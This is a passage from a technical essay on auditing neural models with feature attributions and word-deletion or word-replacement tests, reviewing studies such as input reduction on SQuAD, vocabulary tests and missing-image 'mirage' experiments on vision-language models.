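Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. The first is to check whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The second is to tell someone, such as a loan applicant, whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome. The plain gradient can solve the first task if the changes are small enough, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the input. IG can fail even then, because its scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline.

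They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and compared the attributions for 20 test examples per network with the results of changing the features. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the image datasets. None of the experiments used text.

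The main theorem is a worst-case result. Any rule a user might adopt fails for some pair of models, but a network trained on real questions need not resemble either one. Bilodeau and colleagues also state an average-case result for the simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that the attribution has the wrong sign at x = 1 for at least a quarter of these models. However, their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models.

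The theorem is also about small movements along a continuous scale, whereas an auditor replaces or deletes whole words. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. But if each word can only be present or absent and contributes separately to the output, completeness and linearity make its attribution exactly equal to the effect of removing it. When words can only be present or absent, errors come from interactions between them, as in the cancellation example.

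Model B has only two straight pieces, so the result of Bilodeau and colleagues is more surprising than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. That paper calls the result unsurprising because simple scores cannot capture a highly non-linear model. *Sum-of-Parts* also has its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof depends on there being equally good models that rely on different features. An auditor should therefore recompute the scores after any retraining, even if accuracy has not changed.

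### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times. Their formula implies that about five runs give an over 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and they estimate that ten features would require roughly 20,000.

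This advice seems sound for single deletions. Deleting each word of a ten-word question in turn measures the effect directly and takes ten extra runs, less work than the 20 gradient computations of a typical IG run. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 300,000 ways to replace one word of that question and 40 billion ways to replace two. An auditor can't try them all, but can use attributions to choose where to start. The theorems don't rule out this use, because the auditor makes the edit and reads the model's actual answer. A misleading score wastes some runs and may leave a failure undiscovered, but it can't create a false finding.

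Attributions are useful for choosing edits only if they pick better ones than chance does, and recent evidence suggests that they sometimes do. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the highest-scoring words in language models' inputs with blank characters. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, blanking IG's top words greatly reduced accuracy. However, IG often gave high scores to a few explicitly toxic words and missed others that mattered because of their context.

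*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ran a similar test on 116 internal features of a language model instead of words. IG's scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing each feature, but did not reliably predict the effect's direction. If words behave similarly, the size of a score is modestly useful for choosing which word to edit, but its sign is a poor predictor of the edit's effect.

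### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attributions are faithful if they match what the model relies on, and plausible if they look sensible to people. An attribution can have either property without the other. A score of zero for "symmetrical" in the bricks question would look wrong to most readers, but it would fit the model's behaviour, since replacing the word with "spherical" did not change the answer. An auditor who rejected implausible scores would discard the best evidence of undersensitivity.

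Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, compared words selected using IG with words selected by people. They tested four networks on SQuAD, including QANet and BERT. They scored each word of the passage by the length of its averaged gradient vector. They left out IG's multiplication by the change from the baseline, so completeness does not apply to their scores. They then blanked out words, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model's answer became wrong, and called the removed words the model's rationale.

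For 500 questions, pairs of annotators marked the passage words they considered most important for reaching the answer. They were instructed not to mark only the answer. In the table, precision is the percentage of words in the model's rationale that the annotators also marked, and recall is the percentage of the annotators' marked words that the model's rationale contained.

| Model | Share of passage removed before the answer became wrong | Precision / recall, answer words included | Precision / recall, answer words excluded |
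|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.2% | 94.9 / 17.45 | 22.8 / 5.1 |
| BiDAF | 16.1% | 85.8 / 19.8 | 29.4 / 8.7 |
| QANet | 16.5% | 83.1 / 19.6 | 28.3 / 8.2 |
| DCN | 21.5% | 65.1 / 26.9 | 22.7 / 14.4 |

Most of the agreement came from the answer words. This is partly a result of the method, because a model that must copy its answer from the passage cannot do so once those words are gone. The method also contributed to the low recall, because it stopped removing words as soon as the answer became wrong, whereas people marked everything that seemed helpful. The figures show that the rationales were not very plausible, but provide little evidence about whether they were faithful.

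One example shows how to check the importance scores. DCN was asked what colour pants the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and the passage's only evidence was a phrase about white jerseys with matching white pants. DCN correctly answered "white", but its rationale pointed to the jerseys, so Ramnath and colleagues concluded that its reasoning was not entirely correct. An auditor could test that conclusion by changing the pants to blue in the passage and leaving the jerseys white. If DCN still answered "white", the conclusion would be right.

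*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether importance scores that agree more with human choices are also more faithful to the model. Three language models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which people had marked the important words. The overlap between the highest-scoring words and the words people marked had almost no correlation with a measure of faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value for every model). Each comparison used 351 to 493 examples, so the test could have missed a weak correlation, but a strong one is unlikely. The scores came from attention weights and plain gradients, not IG.

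### Deletion tests

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to remove words and see how the output changes. Two measures became standard after Jay DeYoung and colleagues used them in their ERASER benchmark in 2020. Let r be the set of highest-scoring words, for example the top 20%. Then

sufficiency = F(whole input) − F(only the words in r), and

comprehensiveness = F(whole input) − F(everything except r).

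If the attributions are good, the highest-scoring words alone should preserve the prediction, giving a small sufficiency value, and removing them should sharply weaken it, giving a large comprehensiveness value. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to six language models and notes that together they help distinguish necessary evidence from nearly sufficient evidence.

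In the cancellation example, IG ranks the first word highest. Keeping only that word gives an output of 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.2, and removing it gives 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. The opposite ranking would have given a sufficiency of 0.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2. Both measures therefore favour IG's ranking, which is the better one, but neither shows that the second word's score of zero is misleading, because they test the highest-ranked words. An auditor looking for undersensitivity is more interested in the lowest-ranked words, so it is useful to remove those as well and check that the output hardly changes.

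More generally, deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a film review shrinks to "gorgeous seductive", the model's confidence may fall because the text is odd rather than because information was lost. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes two relevant conditions in its definition of faithfulness: attributions must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changed inputs must be of a kind used in the model's training. Masking a word meets the second condition for models trained to fill in masked words, but not for standard autoregressive models.

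Deletion can also understate a word's importance. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing influential sentences from prompts had a limited effect on the generated text, since a language model can produce plausible text from memory. If a model has memorized a famous person's birthplace, deleting the sentence that states it may not change the answer, even if the model relied on that sentence when it was present.

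### Evaluations of language models in 2026

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a flaw in a gentler version of these tests. The gentler version keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, instead of removing a fixed set of words. It sets the embeddings of the other words to zero and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The flaw is that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores and 18 with IG's. As a result, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and IG only 0.089, where higher is better.

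The correction raises all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 keep half the words on average, and their squares keep about a third. The evaluation repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and combines the results into one number, where higher is again better.

After this correction, IG beat random scores on sufficiency in all three models tested. Averaged over five datasets, IG scored 0.504 against 0.427 and 0.458 against 0.365 on the two smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and 0.601 against 0.510 on Llama-3.1-70B. On comprehensiveness, IG did better than random scores on one of the smaller models (0.864 against 0.779), the same on the other (0.499 each) and slightly worse on the largest (0.366 against 0.377).

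So keeping IG's top words preserved the prediction better than keeping random words did, but removing them did not consistently harm it more than removing random words did. This may be because a long text often contains the same evidence several times. Of the five datasets, BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage, is the closest to the audits discussed here. On BoolQ, IG beat random scores on both measures for the smaller models, but for the 70-billion-parameter model it scored slightly below random on comprehensiveness (0.482 against 0.496). The tests are also limited because zeroed embeddings are still unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

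Basu and Chakraborty asked whether the verdict depends on how the tester removes words. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, covering the sentiment of short and long reviews, the topics of news stories, and whether one sentence follows from another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the top-scoring fifth of the words. Either delete the rest, or replace them with words taken from other examples.
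2. Measure how much of the prediction survives. If s is the model's score for its original answer, the measure is (s for the altered input − s for an empty input) / (s for the full input − s for an empty input).
3. Do the same for 50 random sets of words of the same size.
4. Report the win rate, which is the percentage of random sets that the top-scoring words beat.

One of their examples is the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. Suppose the attributions select "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the tester deletes the other words, the score is 0.72, so (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the increase over the empty input remains, and the win rate is 92%. If the tester replaces the other words instead, the score is 0.61, only 39% of the increase remains, and the win rate falls to 68%.

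For attention-based scores, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Qwen 2.5's win rate on that task barely changed (77.3% and 77.5%). Neither technique is always more lenient, since replacement raised Llama 3.2's win rate on long film reviews from 71.3% to 91.8%.

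The comparison with random words also revealed failures that would otherwise be easy to miss. With deletion, the top-scoring words had a win rate below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations, 14 of which used plain gradients. Some of these rates were just below 50%, which is close to chance, but others were much lower. In several short reviews, the gradients gave the highest score to "a" and little or no importance to the adjectives.

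Basu and Chakraborty also tested ten frontier models on reasoning tasks, deleting steps of the models' written reasoning instead of input words. Raw comprehensiveness and the win rate led to different conclusions in 44% of 120 comparisons, and in 92% of these disagreements only the raw score was positive. Removing anything tends to damage the output, so a high raw score can be very weak evidence that the deleted steps were especially important.

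Basu and Chakraborty left IG out of the tests on the larger language models because it needed too much memory. They tested it on BERT with five datasets and found no example where its top words were significantly better than random ones. This is weaker evidence against IG than it seems, because with 100 random sets per example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing hundreds of examples at once, no example can count as significant unless about a tenth of them reach that minimum.

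### Confirming a score by editing the word

An auditor should treat every attribution as a hypothesis about the model and test it by editing the word. A score near zero suggests that the model ignores the word. To check this, the auditor can replace the word with one that calls for a different answer, then record both the new answer and its probability. In the cancellation example, removing the second word might leave the top answer the same, but the word still has an effect if the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

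The auditor should also edit some randomly chosen words. If these edits expose as many failures as edits to low-scoring words, the attributions haven't helped the search. The auditor should edit some high-scoring words too, since the model can give a large score to a word it doesn't need. Testing both deletion and replacement helps distinguish the model's reaction to a missing word from its reaction to strange text. Deleting a word can also change the remaining words' scores, so the auditor has to recompute them after each deletion.

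## Testing undersensitivity by deleting words

Without the words that determine its answer, a question has no single right answer. A model that keeps giving the same answer with the same confidence was probably not using those words. Researchers published two tests for this in 2018. The vocabulary test deletes words from a whole dataset at once and measures accuracy. Input reduction shortens one question at a time for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

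### The vocabulary test

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the vocabulary test on their image and table networks. It has four steps:

1. Use IG to score the words in every question, and note which word gets the highest attribution in each.
2. Rank all the words by how often they come top.
3. Keep the first k words in the ranking and delete every other word from every question.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on what is left, then repeat with other values of k.

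This gives a curve of accuracy against vocabulary size. If a model needs the content of its questions, accuracy should stay low until the vocabulary includes many nouns and adjectives. An undersensitive model reaches most of its accuracy with only a handful of words.

For the image network, k ranged from 0 to 5,305. At k = 0 every question was empty, and the network still kept 44.3% of its original accuracy of 61.1%, which is about 27% in absolute terms. At k = 1 the only word left was "color", and the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most of this retained accuracy came from the picture and from the network's tendency to give common answers. The network had already kept 44.3% without any words, and most questions were still empty at k = 1 because they don't contain "color". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that generic words such as "color" and "many" lead the network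 to a type of answer, and that it then chooses among the few answers of that type that suit the image.

Neural Programmer kept more than half of its original 33.5% accuracy when all but five items were deleted from the questions: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a symbol that the software adds when part of the question matches the table. However, the network also kept a separate input that marks which columns match the question. This input can carry information from deleted words. For example, it may still mark the "gold" column after "gold" is deleted from a question about gold medals. It can also matter more than any single word. When Neural Programmer chose the operation "first" for the question about which nation earned the most gold medals, the column-matching input had an attribution of 1.96, twice that of the highest-scoring word, "gold" (0.98). The result for tables is therefore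 weaker evidence of undersensitivity than the one for images.

The ranking favours common words because it counts how often each word gets the highest attribution, so an auditor should compare the curve with one that keeps the k most common words instead. The auditor should also count how many answers stay the same after deletion, because accuracy on empty questions includes some lucky guesses on questions that the model originally got wrong and leaves out wrong answers that never changed.

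### Programs chosen from the table alone

With an empty question, Neural Programmer still produces a program, and this program can depend only on the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues call it the table's default program. They list 20 or so different sequences of operations for 320 tables, but the two most common sequences account for 177 of them:

| Default operations | Tables | Typical column names |
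|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, max, print | 109 | date, position, points, competition |
| reset, prev, max, print | 68 | rank, total, gold, silver, bronze, nation |
| reset, reset, first, print | 29 | name, notes, year, nationality, rank |

The column names are those to which IG most often attributed the choice of program. The second row shows that the network had learned to use "prev" on medal tables, which drops the last row. This is sensible when that row contains totals, as it does in many medal tables. But the column names triggered the choice, not the entries in the table, so the network may also drop the last nation from a table without a row of totals.

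On average, 36.9% of the operations that Neural Programmer chose for real questions matched the default ones. For the gold medals question, for example, the default operations were "reset, prev, max, print", and the question changed only the third, from "max" to "first". This made the program worse, because "max" on the correct column works whatever the order of the rows, while "first" does not.

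The 36.9% is hard to interpret without a comparison. A default operation can also be the right one for the question, and every default program on the list begins with "reset", so some matches would occur even if the model used every word. An auditor could compare each program with the default program of a different, randomly chosen table. Only matches in excess of that rate would suggest that the model had relied on the question's own table.

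### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer y for the question x. The importance of the i-th word is the fall in this probability when that word alone is missing:

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ).

This is called the leave-one-out method. The procedure deletes the least important word, checks that the model still gives the same answer, recomputes the importance of the remaining words, and repeats. It stops just before the answer would change. It never uses the correct answer, so it also works on questions that have none recorded.

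Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each word. To save computation, Feng and colleagues used a gradient approximation. If deleting a word is like moving its embedding e to zero, the first-order formula for small changes gives

g(xᵢ) ≈ e · ∂f/∂e,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. One forward and one backward pass give this value for every word. They report that the approximation selected the same words for deletion as the exact calculation. It is also what IG would give with an all-zero baseline and a single step, taken at the real question. The study did not use IG itself, so its results concern plain gradients and leave-one-out scores.

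Always deleting the least important word may not produce the shortest question, because an early deletion can block later ones. Feng and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps several partly shortened questions in parallel and tries deleting any of the few least important words from each. They kept up to five versions at a time, and fewer once the question had shrunk below eight words.

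They applied the method to three networks: DrQA, which answers SQuAD questions; Kazemi and Elqursh's model, which answers questions about images; and BiMPM, which decides whether one sentence follows from another in the SNLI dataset. The shortened inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 2.30 for the image questions and 1.50 for SNLI. One SQuAD paragraph describes how Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the image questions.

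The most instructive case is a paragraph about the Super Bowl, which says the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. DrQA answered Stanford in every row of the table. The two confidence values are for the start and end of the answer.

| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
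| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

Only "Broncos" determines which team the question is about, and the method deleted it first because it had the lowest importance. The remaining question applies equally to both teams, but the model's confidence hardly changed. It fell sharply only when the method deleted "Where", which suggests that DrQA relied more on the type of question than on its subject.

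### What people made of the shortened questions

To test whether people could still answer the shortened examples, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and gave the originals to one group of paid workers and the shortened versions to another. They also showed workers each original with two shortened versions of the same length, one from input reduction and one made by deleting random words, and asked which they preferred. A preference near 50% means that the model's choice of words looked no better to workers than a random choice.

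| Task | Human score, original | Human score, shortened | Preferred to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| Image questions | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither follows nor contradicts | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, second sentence contradicts | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |

The fall in human scores confirms that the deletions removed information people need. The comparison with the model is less fair than it looks, because the method keeps only deletions that leave the model's answer unchanged, so the model was right on all the shortened examples by design. How short the questions became before the model's answer changed is better evidence of undersensitivity.

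Feng and colleagues describe the preferences as almost fifty-fifty. That is true of SQuAD and two of the SNLI groups, but the 61.6% for the image questions is well above half. Input reduction seems to have kept somewhat more sensible words there than random deletion did.

### Importance scores shift after each deletion

In another SQuAD example, the question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the first deletion, "advertisement" was the most important word by leave-one-out. After the second deletion, it was the least important, even though each step had removed only the word that seemed to matter least.

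The two-word formula F = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab) shows how deleting one word can change the other's score. Either word alone keeps F at 0.9, so at first both have a leave-one-out importance of 0. After one is deleted, removing the other lowers F from 0.9 to 0.1, so its importance rises to 0.8. The score for "advertisement" moved in the opposite direction, which can happen when a word matters only because it corrects the effect of another word. Suppose F is 0.9 except when b is present without a, where it is 0.1. At first a has an importance of 0.8 and b has an importance of 0, but after b is deleted, the importance of a also falls to 0.

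Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that the deletion barely changes the output but greatly changes the gradients. A single map of word importance can therefore be misleading about the effect of two or three edits. If an auditor uses scores from the full question to delete the five lowest-scoring words together, four of those scores may no longer hold after the first word is removed. The study did not measure how much IG's scores shift. They might be steadier because IG averages gradients over a path, but they also depend on interactions between words.

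### Whether a nonsensical question has a right response

An obvious objection to these tests is that the question "did" has no correct answer. DrQA and the image network have to answer every question, and keeping the old answer seems no worse than giving any other.

Feng and colleagues reply that a model should then be uncertain. They compare the shortened questions with what Ian Goodfellow and colleagues called "rubbish examples" in 2015, which are images that a person would assign to no category but that a network classifies with high confidence. Even a model that has to choose an answer can spread its probability over many answers, but DrQA's confidence rose to 0.91. Versions of DrQA saved after every round of training gave similar results, so training for too long doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. The problem also wasn't limited to one network. When the researchers gave a different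 network 50 shortened inputs for each SNLI label, it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, so the cause probably lies partly in the data or the training method.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why standard training does not produce the missing uncertainty. They consider models that answer a question Q about an image V, and write A for the answer. Training minimises a loss that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The lowest possible average loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both the question and the image are known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q). The difference is

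H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. If the wording almost gives the answer away, this difference is small, and a model can ignore the image at little cost. Moreover, normal training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to them. The same reasoning holds with the question and the image exchanged. Nothing in DrQA's training penalised a confident answer to "did", and Feng and colleagues later added such a penalty by training models to be uncertain about shortened inputs.

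The reply is convincing about confidence, but it does not show that every shortened question exposes a failure. The image question "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?", and the network still answered "yellow". A person who saw the picture and heard "flower?" might say the same. A fairer test would find the first deletion that leaves the question without a unique answer, and count a failure if the network keeps both its answer and its confidence. Deleting "Broncos" exposes a failure by this standard, and so would many other deletions of a single noun. Later deletions add little evidence, because the question is already unanswerable.

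### Which procedure to use

The vocabulary test suits a developer who has labelled questions and access to the model's gradients, and who wants one measure for the whole model. It requires one IG calculation per question and one run through the dataset for each vocabulary size. However, it treats all questions alike, so it doesn't identify which answers lack support.

Input reduction is better for finding individual failures that a person can inspect. With leave-one-out scores, it needs only the probability of the answer, so an auditor can use it through a company's interface if the interface reports probabilities. Shortening a ten-word question this way takes up to about 55 runs without beam search. For models that write long answers, the auditor must also decide what counts as the same answer, since two responses can have the same meaning but different wording. Auditors of essay scorers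 use a related test that deletes words in order of attribution.

### Deleted words and current language models

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to these tests, deletes words by part of speech instead of by importance. It tests whether shorter prompts save money by giving eight models each question in full and in four shortened versions. Level 1 removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words. Level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and level 3 only nouns and numbers. Level 4 keeps the first 15 words of level 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for three models with reasonable scores on the full questions.

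| Model | Full question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

These curves look much better than the image network's in 2018, because accuracy collapses as content is removed. But part of the collapse comes from the experiment's design, because Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the maximum response length with each level, from 400 tokens to 20. On one multiple-choice dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5's responses averaged 146.7 tokens at level 3, where the limit was 150, and exactly 20 at level 4. Many responses must have been cut off before they reached an answer.

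The BoolQ scores suggest the same. Guessing on its yes/no questions should score around 50%, yet GPT-4o scored 5.7% at level 3. The model was evidently not giving a readable yes or no, but the score doesn't show whether it declined to answer or ran out of space. Only declining would be evidence of appropriate sensitivity. Some of the baselines are also too low to use. Haiku scored 22.4% on the full arithmetic problems with a neutral prompt and 95.1% when asked to reason step by step.

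The results for levels 1 and 2 are more reliable, and they are consistent with both sound and unsound behaviour. A person can often reconstruct a problem without its articles and prepositions, so GPT-5.4's 82.8% at level 1 is not concerning. Its 41.5% at level 2 is harder to judge, because the model may have inferred the missing relations or remembered the problem.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, separated these explanations by cutting off the end of mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. On a set that appeared after the model's release, it reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2.0% correctly. The newer problems may be harder, which could explain some of the fall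 in correct answers but not the complete loss of word-for-word completions. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, answered only 2.4% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly.

In one example, the prompt asked for how many whole numbers above 1 a condition holds, but ended before stating the condition. Qwen2.5-7B filled in the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect power, and solved it. This is a failure by the definition of undersensitivity, because the prompt no longer determined an answer. The cause differs from DrQA's, though, because Qwen2.5-7B did use the missing words, which it recalled from memory.

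Truncation tests can overstate or understate how much a model has memorised. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested seven models on problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Given 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of them exactly. The rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can predict without having seen the problem. Given 40% or 60% of the text, the models produced no exact completions. Models trained further from Qwen2.5-Math, by contrast, showed almost no recall but may still have benefited from the memorised problems.

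An auditor who deletes words should therefore check that the remaining text does not imply them. Anand recommends removing at least 40% of each problem and at least 15 words. He also recommends including problems newer than the model and comparing several model families on the same problems. If all the families restore the same words, those words were probably predictable.

### Removing the whole question

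Some tests of current models remove the question and leave only the answer choices. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models 1,000 such items from each of three benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, usually with four choices.

Some of this success came from superficial clues. The options for one item were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model chose wrongly.

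More often, the models' written reasoning showed them recalling facts, ruling out false statements or trying to infer the question. When a model inferred a question on ARC, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw. This seems right, especially as their prompt told the models to use any strategy necessary, so a model that guessed was following instructions. The same answer would be more worrying if the question had been removed without warning and the model had not mentioned it.

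### Removing the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this with images. They asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures they had not attached, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. On average, the models described details of the missing picture with no sign of doubt in over 60% of cases. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a response a mirage and argue that a sound model should refuse and ask for the missing image.

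They also ran four frontier models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These percentages overstate the problem because they don't account for guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Counting only accuracy above 20%, GPT-5.1 kept about 57%. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, whose radiology questions have yes/no answers, because random guessing would score 50%, which is two thirds of a 75% score. The corrected figure for MicroVQA is still high, so much of GPT-5.1's success there did not depend on the images.

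Models can answer far more questions without the image on some benchmarks than on others. In *MMGist* (2026), accuracy from the text alone was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which is meant to require expert knowledge. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 10% without the image, because that benchmark's text contains few clues to the answers. Such a low score shows only that the models could not guess the right answers. They may still have given confident wrong ones, so an auditor needs to count mirages as well as correct answers.

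Ahmed and colleagues counted mirages using wrong images as well as blank ones. Ten open models answered 1,000 questions, each shown with a blank image, an unrelated image from the same field (such as another X-ray), and an image from a different field. The models responded as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. An automated judge identified these mirages, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 74% for blank images, 38% for images from the same field and 24% for images from a different one. Larger versions of the model did better, with the overall rate falling from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

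Changing the wording of the prompt greatly raised or lowered the rate. On a separate set of questions, telling the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly raised its rate from 45% to 90%. Telling it to abstain when the image did not support the question lowered the rate to 7%, but the model then also declined to answer 38% of questions with the right image. The auditor therefore also needs to test intact questions.

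Asadi and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing, and asking it to guess, lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. A test that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can score without it. To test for undersensitivity, the auditor should remove the image without comment and use the prompt the model will receive in practice. *Mirage Probes* (2026) formalises this as a comparison between M(x, q), model M's response to image x and question q, and M(∅, q), its response to the question alone.

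However, the response without an image doesn't cleanly measure what the model knows from text. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA, an image-question model, with Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on ordinary text questions. Both received the same text, but LLaVA did consistently worse and was overconfident. Training with images had changed how it handled text alone, so a poor score without an image can reflect an unfamiliar kind of input as well as reliance on the picture.

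Few benchmarks remove each input in turn. PoVisLE, a Polish test of image-question models described in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), has one condition without the image and another without the question. Both conditions are needed because a model can depend heavily on the image and still ignore most of the question, as the 2018 image network did.

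## Testing undersensitivity by replacing words

The question "did" has no right answer, so people can disagree about what a model should do with it. Replacing words avoids this problem. "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" is a complete, grammatical question. If the passage describes the renaming of a fort and never mentions Oppenheimer, the right response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model that gives the fort's new name is clearly wrong. The question also resembles the training data more than a shortened one does, so unusual wording is less likely to have caused the error. The remaining difficulty is making sure the new word changes the right answer.

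### Replacing the subject of an image question

Mudrakarta and colleagues tried a simple version of this test on their image network. They chose ten nouns that consistently received low attributions, including "childhood", "copyrights", "jumper" and "tweet", and replaced the subject of each question with each noun in turn. Averaged over the ten nouns, the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

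The network did use some of the other words. When the questions were empty, it retained 44.3% of its accuracy, so at most about 44% of its right answers could have survived the removal of every word. It retained much more when only the subject was replaced, which suggests that the answer often depended on the rest of the question but not on the subject.

However, 75.6% probably overstates the failure. If a photograph contains neither a dog nor a jumper, "no" is the right answer to both "is there a dog?" and "is there a jumper?" Other replacements produce nonsense, such as a question about the colour of a childhood, and the network still outputs one of its 3,000 answers. A better test would replace the subject with another object in the same photograph, for example by asking about the colour of the car instead of the bus when the two colours differ.

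### Searching for a question that keeps the answer

Welbl and colleagues automated the search for word replacements that a model ignores. They mainly tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it further on SQuAD 2.0. That dataset includes unanswerable questions, so BERT had learned to abstain.

They replaced words in two ways. The first swaps a named entity, such as a person, place or date, for another of the same type, so a question about who patronized the monks in Italy becomes one about who patronized the monks in Las Vegas. The second swaps a word for another with the same part of speech, so "patronized" becomes "betrayed". They used language-processing software to collect the substitutes from Wikipedia paragraphs in the training data, with an average of 5,126 entities per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.

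Let q be the original question and ŷ the model's answer to it. The search succeeds if it finds a new question q′ for which

P(ŷ | q′) > P(ŷ | q),

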